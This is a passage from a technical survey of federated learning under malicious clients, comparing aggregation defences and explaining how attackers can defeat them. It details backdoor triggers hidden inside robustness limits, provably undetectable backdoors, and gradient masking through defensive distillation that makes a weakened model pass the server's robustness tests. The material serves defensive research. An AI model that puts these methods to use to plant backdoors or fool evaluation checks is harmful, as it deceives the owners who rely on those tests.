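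The server could restore an honest majority in a maliciously controlled quorum by adding extra updates, if those updates were honest. With three malicious clients out of five, two honest updates would be enough. If the server added half as many honest updates as there were clients in the quorum, the median would resist the attack until three quarters of those clients were malicious.

The synthetic updates in FoundationFL are copies of an update that one of the clients sent. For each parameter, the server finds the highest and lowest values in the quorum. It selects the client whose update is furthest from both sets of extremes and adds copies of it, by default half as many as there are clients. The convergence proof assumes that the server makes the synthetic updates from clean data, so it does not cover the method as Fang and colleagues run it.

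FoundationFL is not a defence against a malicious majority, because Fang and colleagues assume that most clients are honest. In their tests on handwritten digits with 100 clients, the error rate was at most 12% with 45 malicious clients, compared with 5% without an attack. They also tested rounds of 30 clients drawn from 100, but only 20 of the 100 were malicious, so a round would almost never have a malicious majority.

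Attackers who know the selection rule can exploit the copies. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two malicious clients send 5 and 9. The plain median is 1.1, an honest value. Under FoundationFL, the server picks 5, because it is furthest from both extremes (0.9 and 9), and adds two copies of it. The values are then 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 5, 5, 5 and 9, so the median is 5 and the two attackers control the result.

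The same trick works with many parameters when one attacker sends an extreme update and the others send the midpoint between it and the opposite extreme. With the default number of copies, attackers need just over a quarter of the quorum. For example, 26 attackers among 100 clients, together with 50 copies, outnumber the 74 honest clients. The result for 45 malicious clients therefore applies to the attacks that Fang and colleagues tried, but not to every attack by that many clients.

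### Letting separately trained models vote

All these methods protect a single model. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) instead trains many models, each on a small random group of clients, and makes each prediction by majority vote. It assumes that one malicious client can completely ruin a model, so the protection depends only on how many models attackers can reach, regardless of how many rounds they control.

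Let there be $n$ clients, $m$ of them malicious, and let each model use $k$ clients. If one trained a model on every possible group, the share of models without any malicious client would be

$$s = \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose that without an attack, a share $p_1$ of the models gives the leading answer for some input and a share $p_2$ gives the runner-up. In the worst case, every model with a malicious client switches from the leading answer to the runner-up. The first share falls by $1-s$ and the second rises by the same amount, so the leading answer is certain to survive if

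$$p_1 - p_2 > 2(1-s).$$

With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, and ten clients per model, 81.6% of the groups are entirely honest. The malicious clients then cannot change the leading answer, whatever they do, if it leads by more than 36.7 percentage points. This is always the case when more than 68.4% of the models agree on it.

Training a model on every possible group of clients is not feasible, since even 100 clients form about 17 trillion groups of ten. Cao and colleagues trained 500 models on random groups and used their votes to calculate a cautious lower limit for the leading answer's share across all possible groups. This guaranteed correct answers for 88% of the test pictures of handwritten digits when 20 of 1,000 clients were malicious. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, because the 500 groups are a sample.

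The method tolerates fewer attackers than the others. Even if all models agree, the condition can hold only when more than half of the groups are entirely honest. With ten clients per model, this limits the malicious share to just under 7%. With the 35% share in the 2021 experiments, even groups of two would be too large. Smaller groups tolerate more attackers, but each model learns from less data. In the digits experiment, each model had only 600 training pictures.

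Training 500 models also takes a lot of computation, although each client helps to train only five of them on average. The server has to run all 500 for every prediction. But the guarantee works with plain averaging, so each group could use secure aggregation, which the other defences in this section rule out.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach by dividing the clients into groups and training one model per group. If the groups don't overlap, $m$ malicious clients can corrupt at most $m$ models, so an answer is safe when it leads by more than $2m$ votes.

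These guarantees cover changes to the clients but not to the input. An adversarial example is a new input, so the models vote on it separately, and the guarantees don't prevent most models from getting it wrong. A certificate of the model's robustness is a different kind of proof, which covers every allowed change to an input.

### How the defences compare

The main experiments on these methods measured loss, accuracy or error on unaltered inputs, and Fang and colleagues also measured how often backdoors worked. None reported accuracy on adversarial examples.

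| Defence | What it relies on | Malicious share tolerated | Main cost | Robustness to adversarial examples measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMoA | Recognisable clients, most of them honest overall | Any share of a round; 20% of all clients in tests, but about 0.2% in a worked example of the theorem | One stored vector per client | No |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP | Occasional large samples and a limit on honest changes | Any share of a small round; under half of all clients in theory, 25% in tests | Large rounds, full gradients and smaller steps | No |
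| Loss-based clustering | Trusted data and one honest client per round | 50% in tests | Testing every client's model | No |
| FedGreed | Trusted data and one honest client per round | 80% in tests with mildly uneven data | Testing every client's model and several averages | No |
| FoundationFL | An honest majority in every round | 45% in tests; just over 25% can defeat it if attackers exploit the copying | A little extra computation | No |
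| Ensemble of 500 models | Few malicious clients overall | 2% in the digits test; always below 7% with ten clients per model | Training and running 500 models | No |

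## Why adversarial training is a natural target

Attackers who control a single round can use it in many ways. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo and colleagues study attackers who use it to weaken a model's resistance to adversarial examples, but they do not argue in full why anyone would choose that aim. The following argument is a reconstruction from their threat model and from the results of other papers:

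1. The server asks clients for adversarial training but cannot see whether they do it.
2. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal robustness, and a test with one attack gives only an upper bound on it.
3. Robustness is easier to damage than accuracy.
4. Honest federated adversarial training is unstable and costly, so poor or unusual updates arouse less suspicion.
5. The attacker profits later, when people trust the model to withstand evasion.

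### The server cannot watch the training

The server cannot check that clients follow its instruction to train adversarially, and some systems rely on clients even more. In *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), each client reports how accurate the model is on the client's own ordinary and adversarial examples. The server uses these reports to adjust the size of the perturbations that clients train against. A malicious client could presumably raise or lower that size by reporting false figures.

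A client that skips adversarial training may do little harm. Zizzo and colleagues cite research in which a federated model became robust even though some clients skipped it. Clients are dangerous when they send something worse than an ordinary update in a round where they are numerous enough to determine the result.

The server can also test the finished model instead of checking the training. In the 2021 paper, the server keeps some examples of its own, uses them to attack the combined model with PGD, and rejects the model if it performs badly. Hidden training is therefore a problem only if such a test can miss the damage.

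### What a robustness test can show

Suppose a server tests a model on ten pictures using PGD, and an outsider later tries a second attack. Trying attacks cannot fill in the last column of the table, which shows whether the model withstands every change within the limit.

| Picture | Unaltered | PGD | Second attack | Every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | right | right | right | right |
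| 3 | right | right | right | wrong |
| 4, 5, 6 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 8, 9 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |

The server measures 90% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 60% under PGD. The 60% is the model's apparent robustness, meaning its accuracy on the adversarial examples that the defender's own test finds. Its genuine robustness, meaning its accuracy under the worst allowed change to each input, is only 20%.

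The measured figure can be too high, because an attack can fail on a picture that still has a weakness. It can never be too low, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Trying more attacks brings the figure closer to the truth. Only pictures 1, 2 and 3 survive both attacks, so someone who ran both would report 30%, which is still too high because neither attack found the weakness in picture 3.

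Ordinary accuracy is even less informative. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy could have genuine robustness anywhere from 0% to 90%. In their 2020 paper *FAT*, Zizzo and colleagues trained a federated model on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, without using adversarial examples. The model correctly classified 82.61% of unaltered characters and none of those that PGD had altered.

The same paper shows how much measured robustness depends on the strength of the test. When Zizzo and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps from 40 random starting points, the measured robustness of all their FEMNIST models fell by 10% to 20%. The drop was larger than they had expected, and they could not yet explain it. No attacker had tampered with these models, so even an honest server may overestimate robustness by that much.

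### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that in some settings no practical test can detect a backdoor, so better testing won't always solve the problem.

They consider a customer who pays a company to train a classifier with two possible answers, +1 and −1. The company delivers a classifier $\tilde h$ and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can take any input $x$ and quickly compute a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

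$$\|x' - x\| \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test $A$ can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier $h$. Formally,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$.

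Suppose the honest training method were perfect, so that $h$ had no adversarial examples. Every input to $\tilde h$ would still have one, yet any efficient test would almost always give the same result for both classifiers. The proof does not depend on how the test works, so it also covers future tests.

One way to build such a backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check:

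1. The company treats most of each input as a message and a small part of it, such as the last digits of some numbers, as space for a signature.
2. It adds a routine to the classifier that checks whether the signature matches the message.
3. If the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its answer. Otherwise it answers as before.

An ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature. Without the key, a person would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ. In the paper's example, the customer is a bank that uses the classifier to approve loans, and the company sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

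This construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. It hides the backdoor from people who can only query the classifier, but someone who reads the weights might recognise the signature check.

A different construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. One of them computes

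$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The vectors $g_i$ are random and fixed before training, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The company draws the $g_i$ from a doctored distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector to $x$ shifts the contents of each bracket by about one half. Since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Distinguishing the doctored vectors from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that modern cryptography assumes are hard.

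The company in these proofs has more freedom than malicious clients. It runs all of training, and in the signature construction it can also extend the network. Malicious clients can set only the parameters of a network the server designed, so they would have to fit a signature check into the existing layers. The cosine construction requires tampering with random numbers at the start of training, whereas the attackers in the 2021 paper wait until training is nearly over.

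Honest clients might also train the model further and disturb the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that further gradient training leaves it unchanged. This would help a dishonest company, but in a federated system the clients would soon notice the model had stopped learning. The theorem is more useful here as a limit on what testing can prove than as a plan for attacking a federated model.

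### Replies to the theorem

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the cosine construction's key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. Because no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones, the same search must also work on honest networks, which therefore had little robustness for an attacker to remove. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still stands, but the key gives its holder no special power. The signature construction avoids this problem if the original classifier is robust, because finding any adversarial example then requires forging a signature.

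Bogdanov and colleagues also built a backdoor for deep networks that even a test with unlimited computing time could hardly detect. The network's first layer must be random, fixed and compress the input, and its later layers can stretch or shrink distances only by a limited amount. Given an input, someone with the backdoor key can find a very different one that gets almost the same output, which is the opposite of the usual adversarial example. Adversarial training is not meant to prevent this, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an attacker can undermine it.

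Other extensions cover more realistic models but offer weaker guarantees or need stronger assumptions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models, rewriting them so that nobody can see how they work. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical. By their account, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies to modern image classifiers, but its evidence is that the backdoors survived several known defences.

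The most hopeful reply is that an owner may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. The paper illustrates the method with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks the program for $x+u$, then for $y-u$, and then for the sum of the two results, in which $u$ cancels out. Each of the three answers is wrong about 15% of the time, so one attempt fails at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right.

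The same idea can protect a classifier. The owner asks it about random inputs that look like ordinary data, instead of the suspicious input, and works out the answer from those responses. An attacker cannot corrupt the responses to many ordinary inputs without lowering the model's accuracy. However, the owner needs a rule that relates these responses to the correct answer for the suspicious input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have such rules when the correct labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models, but nothing suggests that the labels of photographs follow such simple functions.

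Randomized smoothing, a more widely applicable defence, adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers. The 2022 paper proves that smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change and the correct answers vary smoothly. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise may be able to plan a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker targeting one input can corrupt the model's answers for everything near it, so averaging over its neighbours does not help.

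A server could also require each client to prove cryptographically that it followed the training instructions. This would remove much of the secrecy the attack depends on. But producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and the cosine construction shows that the proof must also cover the client's random numbers. Even with such a proof, a client could presumably run the correct program on false data.

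### Whether robustness is easier to damage

The best direct evidence comes from the convergence attack in *FAT*, which Zizzo and colleagues took from earlier work by Baruch and colleagues. It is an example of the slow attack that momentum guards against, in which attackers repeat a small, inconspicuous error every round. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values and all send

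$$\mu + k\sigma.$$

Zizzo and colleagues used $k = -1.5$ against the trimmed mean, which makes the malicious value low but keeps it within the range of honest ones. An aggregation rule that discards outliers may keep this value and discard more extreme honest ones.

In the experiment, 51 clients took part in every round and 24 of them were malicious, the most that the trimmed mean was set to tolerate. For each parameter, this version of the rule averages the $51 - 2 \times 24 = 3$ values closest to the median. If at least two of the 27 honest values are below the attackers' value, the median and the other two averaged values all come from attackers. For normally distributed honest values, this happens for about 55% of the parameters. The attackers therefore determine much of the update without exceeding the tolerance threshold, although they cannot move it far.

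Zizzo and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. They used 12 malicious clients and $k = -1$ against Bulyan.

| Data and aggregation rule | Robust accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy without attack | Ordinary accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 92.82% | 46.20% | 99.03% | 93.98% |
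| MNIST, Bulyan | 92.71% | 79.01% | 99.06% | 96.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean | 69.07% | 50.54% | 85.07% | 70.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 69.97% | 60.09% | 88.94% | 78.09% |

On MNIST with the trimmed mean, robust accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points and ordinary accuracy by five. The table understates the damage because it reports the peak robust accuracy, 46.20%, which soon dropped further. Bulyan limited the loss of robust accuracy to about 14 points, though it faced half as many attackers.

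The Fashion-MNIST results give much weaker support. With the trimmed mean, robust accuracy fell by 19 points and ordinary accuracy by 15. With Bulyan, ordinary accuracy fell slightly more than robust accuracy, by 11 points compared with 10. A server monitoring accuracy would also notice the attack on MNIST, where the error rate on unaltered digits rose from about 1% to 6%.

Krum gave similarly mixed results without any attackers. On MNIST, using Krum instead of plain averaging lowered robust accuracy by nine points and ordinary accuracy by less than two. On Fashion-MNIST, only ordinary accuracy fell.

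A possible explanation for the MNIST results is that robustness requires a safety margin around each picture. Suppose a picture is 0.32 from the nearest boundary where the model's answer becomes wrong, and changes of up to 0.3 are allowed. If a bad update reduces that distance to 0.27, the model still classifies the original picture correctly, but some allowed changes now make it answer wrongly. Adversarial training pushes the boundary only just past the limit, so many pictures may have a margin this thin. On a harder task, more pictures are already close to the boundary, so the same shift also lowers ordinary accuracy.

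On some tasks, robustness is therefore easier to damage. Attackers who control the quorum rely less on this because they can replace the whole model with one they have prepared. They can deliberately preserve ordinary accuracy and even make the model appear robust by masking the gradients that PGD follows, as Zizzo and colleagues did in a separate attack on Krum.

### Whether honest failures provide cover

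Any sudden loss of robustness would look suspicious if honest adversarial training ran smoothly, but in the 2020 experiments it did so only under easy conditions. With 51 clients that held similar data and took part in every round, robust accuracy on MNIST was 90.92%, compared with 92.76% when one computer had all the data. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy was 69.41% with the clients and 80.35% with one computer.

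The FEMNIST experiment was closer to real use, with 3,500 users who each had their own handwriting. Three users took part in each of the 2,500 rounds. When adversarial examples made up half or all of each batch, the usual choices, training was unstable and never converged. Zizzo and colleagues got it to work by using 10% adversarial examples for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. Robust accuracy then reached 33.69%, and ordinary accuracy was 72.28%, about ten points lower than without adversarial training. With other shares between 50% and 90% after the first 200 rounds, robust accuracy was as low as 27.68%.

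Federated learning caused only part of the failure. Centralized training on all the FEMNIST data also failed at the usual settings, and with a similar gradual start it reached only 37.21% robust accuracy. But someone with all the data can search for good settings much more easily than a server that has none.

One early result was more encouraging. Chen, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, simulated 1,000 devices, none of them malicious, with 10% taking part in each round. By combining adversarial training with smoothing, they came close to centralised training on a measure of provable robustness, even when half of each device's pictures came from one class.

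More recent work has mainly reduced the memory, computation and communication that federated adversarial training requires. Adversarial training benefits from large models, which many phones lack the memory to train. Tang and colleagues split the model into modules that clients train one after another. This cut memory use by 80% and made training up to 10.8 times faster, with almost the same accuracy and robustness. In *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025), clients train and send only a small set of added weights. For the paper's largest model, this roughly halved the memory needed and cut the time to upload an update from about 50 seconds to less than one. *SAFE* (2026), a federated system for brain-computer interfaces, saves computation by creating adversarial examples in a single step, although one-step attacks are usually weaker than PGD.

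Results have also improved. With a model already trained on a large image collection, Lorica reached 57.5% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.5% for ordinary federated adversarial training. Each client in that test kept its own final layer, so the figure is an average over personalised models. *FedAPT* (2025) trains only the prompts of models that process both images and text, and outperformed five other methods on ordinary and adversarial inputs across eleven datasets.

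Uneven data is still a serious problem. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi et al., 2025) found that ordinary accuracy fell from 66% when clients had similar pictures to 27% when each client had only two classes. Robust accuracy fell from 52% to about 25%. With 40% data sharing, ordinary accuracy rose to 70% and robust accuracy to 55%, but sharing data sacrifices some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

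Uneven data also makes malicious updates harder to recognise. Qi and colleagues trained 15 clients on uneven data, with one malicious client deliberately using wrong labels. When they plotted the clients' weights, the malicious client was among some honest clients that had drifted away from the rest. A server that excluded every unusual update would have excluded those honest clients too.

Qi and colleagues therefore group similar clients and remove only the outliers within each group. This worked better than the median or trimmed mean when 5% to 15% of clients were malicious. They note that most methods for federated adversarial training assume all clients are honest. Their filter measures each update's distance from its group's median, so it would presumably fail in a group where most clients were attackers.

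Uneven data thus helps attackers hide somewhat from a server that inspects individual updates. It helps less if the server measures the combined model's robustness after every round, because a large and lasting drop would still be noticeable. To avoid detection, attackers also need the combined model to pass the robustness test.

### What the attacker gains later

An attacker benefits from a loss of robustness only after the owner has released the model and someone relies on it to resist altered inputs, for example to detect malware or read road signs. In the 2021 threat model, the hidden weakness must work within the same limit on input changes that the defender tests, so the attacker can defeat the model under conditions where its owner believes it is safe.

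How much an attacker gains from this depends on how robust the model would otherwise have been. In the 2020 experiments, honest federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 70.29% ordinary accuracy and 35.59% accuracy under PGD. PGD therefore already caused errors on about half of the images the model normally classified correctly, and an attacker could exploit this without poisoning anything. On MNIST the share was only about 8%, so an attacker had much more to gain from poisoning.

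Without adversarial training, a federated model has almost no robustness for an attacker to remove. Xiong and colleagues trained federated models on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked them with adversarial examples made with another client's model. Accuracy had been between 76% and 98%, and it fell below 1% in every case. The attacker needed only one client and never had to send a false update. Models trained with adversarial training kept between 23% and 84% accuracy under the same attacks, which gives an attacker a reason to poison the training.

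Many federated systems do not use adversarial training. According to Xiong and colleagues, methods based on plain federated averaging are still the most widely adopted, and these include it only if the operator adds it.

Even where clients do train adversarially, an attacker may prefer an ordinary backdoor, which works on any classifier and uses a fixed mark instead of a new change computed for each input. An attacker who can put a visible sticker on an object may not need to poison the model at all, because training against tiny changes to every pixel doesn't guarantee protection against large changes to a few. Weakening the adversarial training makes more sense for an attacker who wants to alter many different inputs without anyone noticing, or who expects the owner to search for backdoors, since this weakness leaves no trigger to find.

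## How a model can look robust without being so

Attackers who replace an adversarially trained model with a weakened one have to get it past the owner's tests. In their 2021 threat model, Zizzo and colleagues give the attackers three aims:

1. The model classifies ordinary inputs accurately.
2. It scores well when the defender attacks it with PGD, using the largest L-infinity change the defender tests.
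3. It has a hidden weakness that lets the attackers cause errors without exceeding that limit.

The server in this model accepts a round only if ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD are each at least 90% of what they were in the previous round.

The second and third aims are compatible only because PGD searches for adversarial examples and can fail to find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes gradient masking as the absence of useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. The examples still exist, but following the slope of the loss does not lead to them. Zizzo and colleagues hid a weakness from PGD in two ways, with a small backdoor trigger and with a discredited defence called defensive distillation.

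### A trigger inside the limit

The trigger is a pattern of faint vertical stripes. On MNIST, the stripes change pixels by 0.1, while adversarial training and the defender's PGD test both allow changes of up to 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the stripes change pixels by 6/255, and the limit is 8/255. The attackers train the model adversarially but also train it to output a class of their choice whenever the stripes are present.

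A robust model could not have this backdoor. It would classify every allowed input around the original picture correctly, including the picture with the stripes added. The trigger lies inside the box that PGD searches, and the attack depends on PGD not finding it.

PGD can miss the trigger because it starts near an ordinary picture and follows the slope of the loss from there. Suppose the stripes brighten half of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture, and the model responds only to the complete pattern. A random starting point is equally likely to brighten or darken each pixel, so the chance that it brightens all 392 is about one in 10<sup>118</sup>, and the slope nearby doesn't lead towards the pattern. Real networks react somewhat to partial patterns, which gives PGD a slope to follow, so its chance of finding the trigger is higher and has to be measured.

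Evidence from other settings suggests that such triggers can be fragile. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the training data contained a backdoor but the training itself was honest. The backdoor worked every time with ordinary training, at all four levels of poisoning, but at most 5% of the time with PGD adversarial training. This is probably because PGD's search around clean pictures found inputs similar to the triggered ones, and the model learned the right answer for them.

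A malicious client controls its own training and can avoid this. But the trigger might gradually stop working as honest clients train the model further, which gives the attackers another reason to wait until training is nearly over.

Adversarial training does not always protect a model against backdoors. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that the outcome depends on the kind and size of the changes a model trains against. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies in which robust models seemed more vulnerable to backdoors.

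### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation hides adversarial examples without any trigger. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it as a real defence and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. It concerns the last step of a classifier. The network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

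$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation works as follows:

1. Train one network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Train a second network at the same temperature, using the teacher's probabilities as labels.
3. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

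Removing the temperature is what masks the gradients. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one has a logit 5 higher than the other. At a temperature of 1, the other class gets a probability of about 0.7%. At a temperature of 100, the softmax divides the logits by 100 first, so the network must learn a gap of 500 to produce the same probability. When the temperature goes back to 1, the gap is still 500, and the probability of the other class becomes

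$$\frac{1}{1+e^{500}} \approx e^{-500} \approx 10^{-217}.$$

The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10<sup>−45</sup>, so the computer stores zero.

The gradient vanishes with it. For the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers normally use, the gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i,$$

where $y$ is the correct class. If $p_y$ is stored as 1 and every other probability as 0, all the terms are zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the picture stays at its random starting point however many steps PGD takes. The defender means to measure accuracy under the worst allowed change but actually measures accuracy under random noise.

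PGD ignores the size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would not stop it. PGD fails only if the other class's probability rounds to zero, which requires a gap of roughly 100. With a training temperature of 100, that is a gap of 1 during training. In the two-class example, the masking therefore covers any picture the network classified correctly with more than about 73% confidence during training.

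Anyone who knows about the distillation can undo its effect. Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient shrinks the gap of 500 back to 5 and restores the gradient. The division does not change which logit is largest, so an adversarial example found this way also fools the original model.

Carlini and Wagner introduced this attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). In their MNIST test, distillation at a temperature of 100 increased the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482. An existing attack that alters a few pixels succeeded on 0.45% of pictures. After they rescaled the logits and made two smaller changes, it succeeded on 96.4%, compared with 86% for an ordinary network. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they fooled distilled networks on every picture they tried and found that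 the temperature did not affect how large a change the attack needed.

### The experiment on Krum

In their 2020 paper on federated adversarial training, Zizzo and colleagues used this failed defence as an attack. All 51 clients, 24 of them malicious, took part in every round, and the server combined their updates with Krum. Each malicious client distilled the shared model at a temperature of 100 and sent the result to the server.

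| Data | Attack on training | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD | Under transfer attacks | Under PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 97.41% | 81.82% | not reported | not reported |
| MNIST | Distillation | 88.42% | 81.99% | 12.64% | 0.29% |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 85.49% | 70.02% | not reported | not reported |
| Fashion-MNIST | Distillation | 77.33% | 67.41% | 33.74% | 4.19% |

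A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target, so it does not need the target's gradients.

A server that checked only PGD accuracy would have detected almost nothing on MNIST, though the model had practically no robustness left. Ordinary accuracy fell more noticeably, by nine points on MNIST, as the error rate on unaltered digits rose from under 3% to almost 12%. Both attacked models would have narrowly passed the 90% rule from the 2021 paper even if the whole drop had come in one round.

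The PGD figures are from each model's highest-scoring round. The figures for rescaled logits are averages taken after the attack had settled, which took 15 rounds on MNIST and 100 on Fashion-MNIST, so the experiment does not show that one round was enough.

The 24 attackers were within Krum's tolerance threshold, so they did not control the quorum. They succeeded because Krum selects an update by its overall distance from the others and outputs it whole. When they distilled the entire network, their updates were too far from the honest ones and Krum rejected them, so they retrained only the layer with the fewest weights. This can be enough because enlarging the weights in one layer also enlarges the logits.

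Krum's scoring allowed malicious updates to differ considerably from honest ones. With these numbers, each score adds up the squared distances to an update's 25 nearest neighbours. If the 24 malicious updates are identical, each has 23 neighbours at distance zero, so only two honest updates add to its score. An honest update's score counts 25 others that all differ from it. If the honest updates are all equally far apart, a malicious one can be about 3.5 times as far from them as they are from each other and still get the best score.

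The same attack failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which in this experiment averaged the values closest to the median for each parameter. Suppose the attackers need a certain weight to be 0.3 while the honest clients send values near 0.02. With 27 honest clients and 24 malicious ones, the median is an honest value, and so are the values closest to it. The server therefore discards the 0.3, whereas Krum might have accepted the update containing it. Zizzo and colleagues explain that this averaging prevents the fine control over the weights that distillation requires.

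### The same attack with a controlled quorum

This protection disappears when the attackers hold a majority. In the 2021 experiments, the attackers could set every weight in the rounds they controlled and did not need to stay close to the honest updates.

| Data | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest | 98.78% | 92.03% |
| MNIST | Distilled | 97.23% | 95.22% |
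| MNIST | With trigger | 98.81% | 94.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 72.71% | 40.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled | 78.35% | 44.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | With trigger | 74.70% | 32.47% |

The distilled models meet the first two aims much better than in 2020. On MNIST, distillation lowers ordinary accuracy by less than two points, compared with nine in 2020. On CIFAR-10, the distilled model beats the honest one on both measures, so a server that rejects a model only when scores fall would accept it. The attackers chose temperatures of 100 for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-10 to match the honest model's PGD score.

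The trigger results are less convincing. On CIFAR-10, the model with the trigger reaches only 81% of the honest model's PGD accuracy. If the previous round's model had scored as well as the honest one, the server would have rejected the replacement under its 90% rule. Zizzo and colleagues do not report how often the stripes caused the intended error, so it is unclear how well this attack meets the third aim even on MNIST.

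### Stronger tests

A competent defender would not rely on PGD alone, and researchers knew how to expose this kind of masking before either of these experiments. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed five warning signs:

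- A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients works better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
- Raising the limit does not make the attack more successful.

The models from the Krum experiment show the second sign, since transfer attacks cut their accuracy on MNIST to 12.64%, while PGD left it at 81.99%. A federated server could presumably make this comparison with little computation by testing the new model on adversarial examples made for the previous round's model, which it already has.

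A model that shows none of these signs may still not be robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised the habit of treating it as a conclusive test.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed the weakness that distillation exploits. The cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the logits, although the model's answers do not. They proposed a different loss for PGD to climb, the difference of logits ratio:

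$$\frac{m - z_y}{a - b},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $m$ is the largest logit of any other class, and $a$ and $b$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the logits are 10, 5 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/8. If they are 1,000, 500 and 200, it is −500/800, which is the same. Enlarging the logits therefore no longer hides the slope.

The AutoAttack test suite combines four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a form of the new loss. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

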